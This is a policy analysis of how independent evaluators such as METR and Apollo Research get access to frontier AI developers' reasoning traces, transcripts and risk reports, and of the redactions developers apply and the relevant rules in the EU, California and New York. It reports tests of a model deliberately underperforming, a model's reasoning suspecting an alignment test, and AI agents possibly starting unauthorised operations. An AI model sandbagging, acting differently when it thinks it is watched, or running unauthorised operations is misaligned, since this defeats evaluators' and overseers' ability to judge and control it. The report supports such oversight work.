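Evaluators who run their own tests still need the model's reasoning, which a developer can withhold. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, have had access to this reasoning in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment.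 None of the comparison runs showed such signs. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been too confident about how the model would behave outside a test.

Outsiders need no special permission to test a model after its release. METR lists 15 reports on its model evaluations since 2023. It produced three of them, all on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developer's involvement. METR has the transcripts of the tests it ran for those three reports, but not the records of the developers' own tests.

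### What OpenAI's contracts allow testers to publish

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers sign a confidentiality agreement and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

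The contracts treat an unreleased model's outputs as OpenAI's confidential information, even when testers obtained them with their own questions. A tester who finds something alarming before release therefore can't publish the transcript without OpenAI's consent. The agreement Roche offered the Tamiflu reviewers would have kept its terms confidential, and OpenAI's contracts do the same, although OpenAI has since made some of the terms public. One published excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

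The company's right of approval doesn't always lead to large cuts. METR's Lucas Sato wrote on the website LessWrong that METR had redacted three things from its GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. That is probably true, but the longer extracts would have helped readers judge METR's interpretation of the model's reasoning.

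METR also had to rely on OpenAI's word about some records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could have checked this claim if it had been given those results.

### What developers gave METR in 2026

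METR's terms have varied a great deal, even within one year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

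| METR's work | What METR had | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company exercise | The most capable internal models, with their full reasoning, and non-public information | Could redact its own information or withdraw, but not block the report | Some supporting details, often without a note to readers |
| October review | Anthropic's private risk report | Could redact or block the review | Nothing |
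| November assessment | Eleven weeks at Anthropic, internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed the most from the assessment for which METR had seen the most confidential information, and nothing from the review that Anthropic had the power to block. An evaluator who sees more confidential information has more to leave out, so better access for evaluators doesn't automatically give the public more evidence.

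In the four-company exercise, METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small unauthorised operation but could not have made it hard to shut down. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR said it had left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important to its conclusions, and had avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It explained that its work depends on good relations with developers. METR's silence about a company therefore does not mean that it found nothing to criticise.

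### What Anthropic's public reports left out

Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its risk reports and has shown METR a fuller one. In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using a version with five passages missing from the public one. In May, METR published a review of another report, concluding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of low risk from automated AI research. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

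In the October review, examples that Anthropic had included in the private version of its report but withheld from the public one led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was a light one based only on the report, so METR had not inspected the monitoring itself. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

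The two versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using the private figures, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was.

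In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for the November assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the team's size as the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which comes to roughly half a year of work for one person. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

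METR's headline estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. On the company's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

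Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is serious, since detailed evidence of how a company speeds up its research could help others do the same. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't judge whether they would have reached METR's conclusion from the same evidence. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

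On 15 October, while this work was under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would get "employee-like access". Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't block publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

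These terms are much better than a right of approval. But for the November assessment, which began two months before the announcement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower categories lead to fewer redactions.

### Whether evaluators can stand in for the public

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

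Gyges is right about authority, but the evidence on independence is mixed. METR accepts free use of the models but no payment for its evaluations or risk assessments, and it has published several conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. METR is hard to dismiss as a mouthpiece, but a company can still limit what an independent-minded evaluator sees.

Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, one that would apply even to a perfectly independent evaluator. Cotra argues that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An AI evaluator therefore has to rely on personal judgement much more than an accountant who checks a company's books against established rules, so other experts need to see the evidence and argue about it. The November assessment supports this point, because the choice of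 analysis alone moved the estimate from barely any speed-up to nearly a threefold one.

### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU has gone further than the United States towards giving a regulator actual transcripts. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code, while Meta refused.

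A company that signs the Code must send the AI Office a report on each model the Code covers. The report must give all evaluation results relevant to serious risks and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These can be transcripts if the test is of an agent. The company must also include any transcript that significantly affects the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can then ask for a larger random sample.

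Random selection stops a company from sending only flattering examples, but a sample of five transcripts can easily miss a problem. In the hypothetical evaluation where a model copied answers in 15 of 100 runs, five random transcripts would include at least one of those runs only 56% of the time. If the model had copied in just one run, the chance would be 5%. The right to ask for more transcripts is therefore more useful than the first five. The company also draws the sample itself, so the AI Office could guard against selective sampling by asking for a numbered list of every run and choosing the numbers.

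The public sees none of these samples under the Code. Companies must publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. In principle, outsiders could request the full reports under the EU freedom of information law that the Tamiflu reviewers used to get documents from EMA. But the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, so a requester would probably face a dispute like the one over clinical study reports.

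The Code also calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators should get "appropriate" access and usually at least 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define "appropriate", and that evaluators have often had much less time. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

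### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

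SB 53 allows developers to redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law doesn't require them to publish the transcripts behind their summaries or routinely give those transcripts to officials.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to keep those records for five years after withdrawing the model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The revised act takes effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, relies on published safety frameworks and summaries.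 It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The original New York rule would have prevented a company from deleting evidence before an investigator asked for it. It would not have made any records public, and it would have posed little risk to the company's secrets.

At the federal level, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge like this gives outsiders no right to see particular records.

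### Proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make "appropriate" more precise. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Put questions to it, read its reasoning and test versions with fewer safeguards | Train it further on the evaluator's data and see how likely it was to choose each word | Inspect and change its internal workings |
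| The developer's own evaluations | Statements about the results | Detailed descriptions of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, Level 2 for large jumps in capability, and Level 3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation. They think developers can already achieve Level 2. They based the levels on public information, so they may have missed more generous private arrangements.

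An evaluator at Level 1 or 2 could run many useful tests but could not check how the developer had scored its own tests. Charnock and colleagues reserve transcripts for Level 3, which is too high for checking published scores. The greatest security risk at Level 3 is access to the model's internal workings, and reading a transcript doesn't require that. They do say a company can mix levels, so a developer could give an evaluator Level 1 access to the model and Level 3 access to the records.

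Evaluators who get more records also need more time to check them. If they had only a few days before a release, they would barely have time to open the transcripts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels by how confident an audit should make its readers, rather than by what the auditor receives. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time and take some of the company's information on trust. At the highest, they would verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tried to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for advanced AI developers and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Combining the two schemes would be useful, because an auditor who claims a high level of assurance should be able to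 say which records supported it.

### Hazardous content and leaked questions

Some transcripts are dangerous to publish. In a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a good answer may contain the help that the developer wants to keep from the public. Other transcripts could show how to get around a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive passages that are not central to the result, and sharing the most hazardous records only with evaluators who have strong security. These dangers are a good reason to restrict access to transcripts of weapons tests, but a weak reason to withhold transcripts of ordinary coding tasks.

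Publishing a test's questions can also ruin the test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can keep the questions private while the test is in use and release the transcripts once they retire it, or they can publish a few questions as examples and withhold the rest. If they need to share everything sooner, they can post the transcripts in an encrypted file with the password beside it. This keeps out most programs that collect training data, but not a developer determined to cheat.

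### Users' privacy

Privacy is a much smaller problem for AI evaluations than for drug trials, because testers usually write the prompts and most transcripts involve no patient or customer. It becomes serious when investigators need logs of real use, such as after an accident, because those logs may contain a customer's emails, code or medical questions. Developers can remove identifying details and let evaluators read the rest in a secure system, but removing those details can also remove useful evidence, as it does with patients' records.

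### Trade secrets

Anyone who reads a full evaluation log can learn how a developer instructs its agents, which tools it gives them and how much computing power it uses. Evaluators who work with several developers might also tell one what they learned from another, even by accident. METR guards against this with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

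Another remedy is to limit redactions to narrow categories, as Anthropic has promised to do. Setting an expiry date on redactions would also help, because last year's agent instructions may be of little use to a rival.

Technical methods could protect both the developer and the evaluator. A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer would put its model in the enclave, and the evaluator would add its secret questions. An agreed program would then run the test and release only the agreed results. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools are still too slow for very large computations, and that enclaves require everyone to be online at the same time.

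If only the score leaves the enclave, evaluators can't tell whether the model copied its answers. They would have to run a transcript scanner inside the enclave too and release its counts with enough excerpts for a person to check them.

### Security

Every outside organisation that holds a copy of the records is another target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models in March and ran up a large bill (METR, 2026). In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive either time, but called both incidents near misses.

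Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, access only to the records an evaluator needs, and a log of every file the evaluator opens. Developers' staff would have to set this up, though a single contact person at the company could reduce the work. Evaluators can also read the records on the developer's computers, as METR's embedded team can at Anthropic. That leaves fewer copies to steal but lets the developer cut off an evaluator's access at any time.
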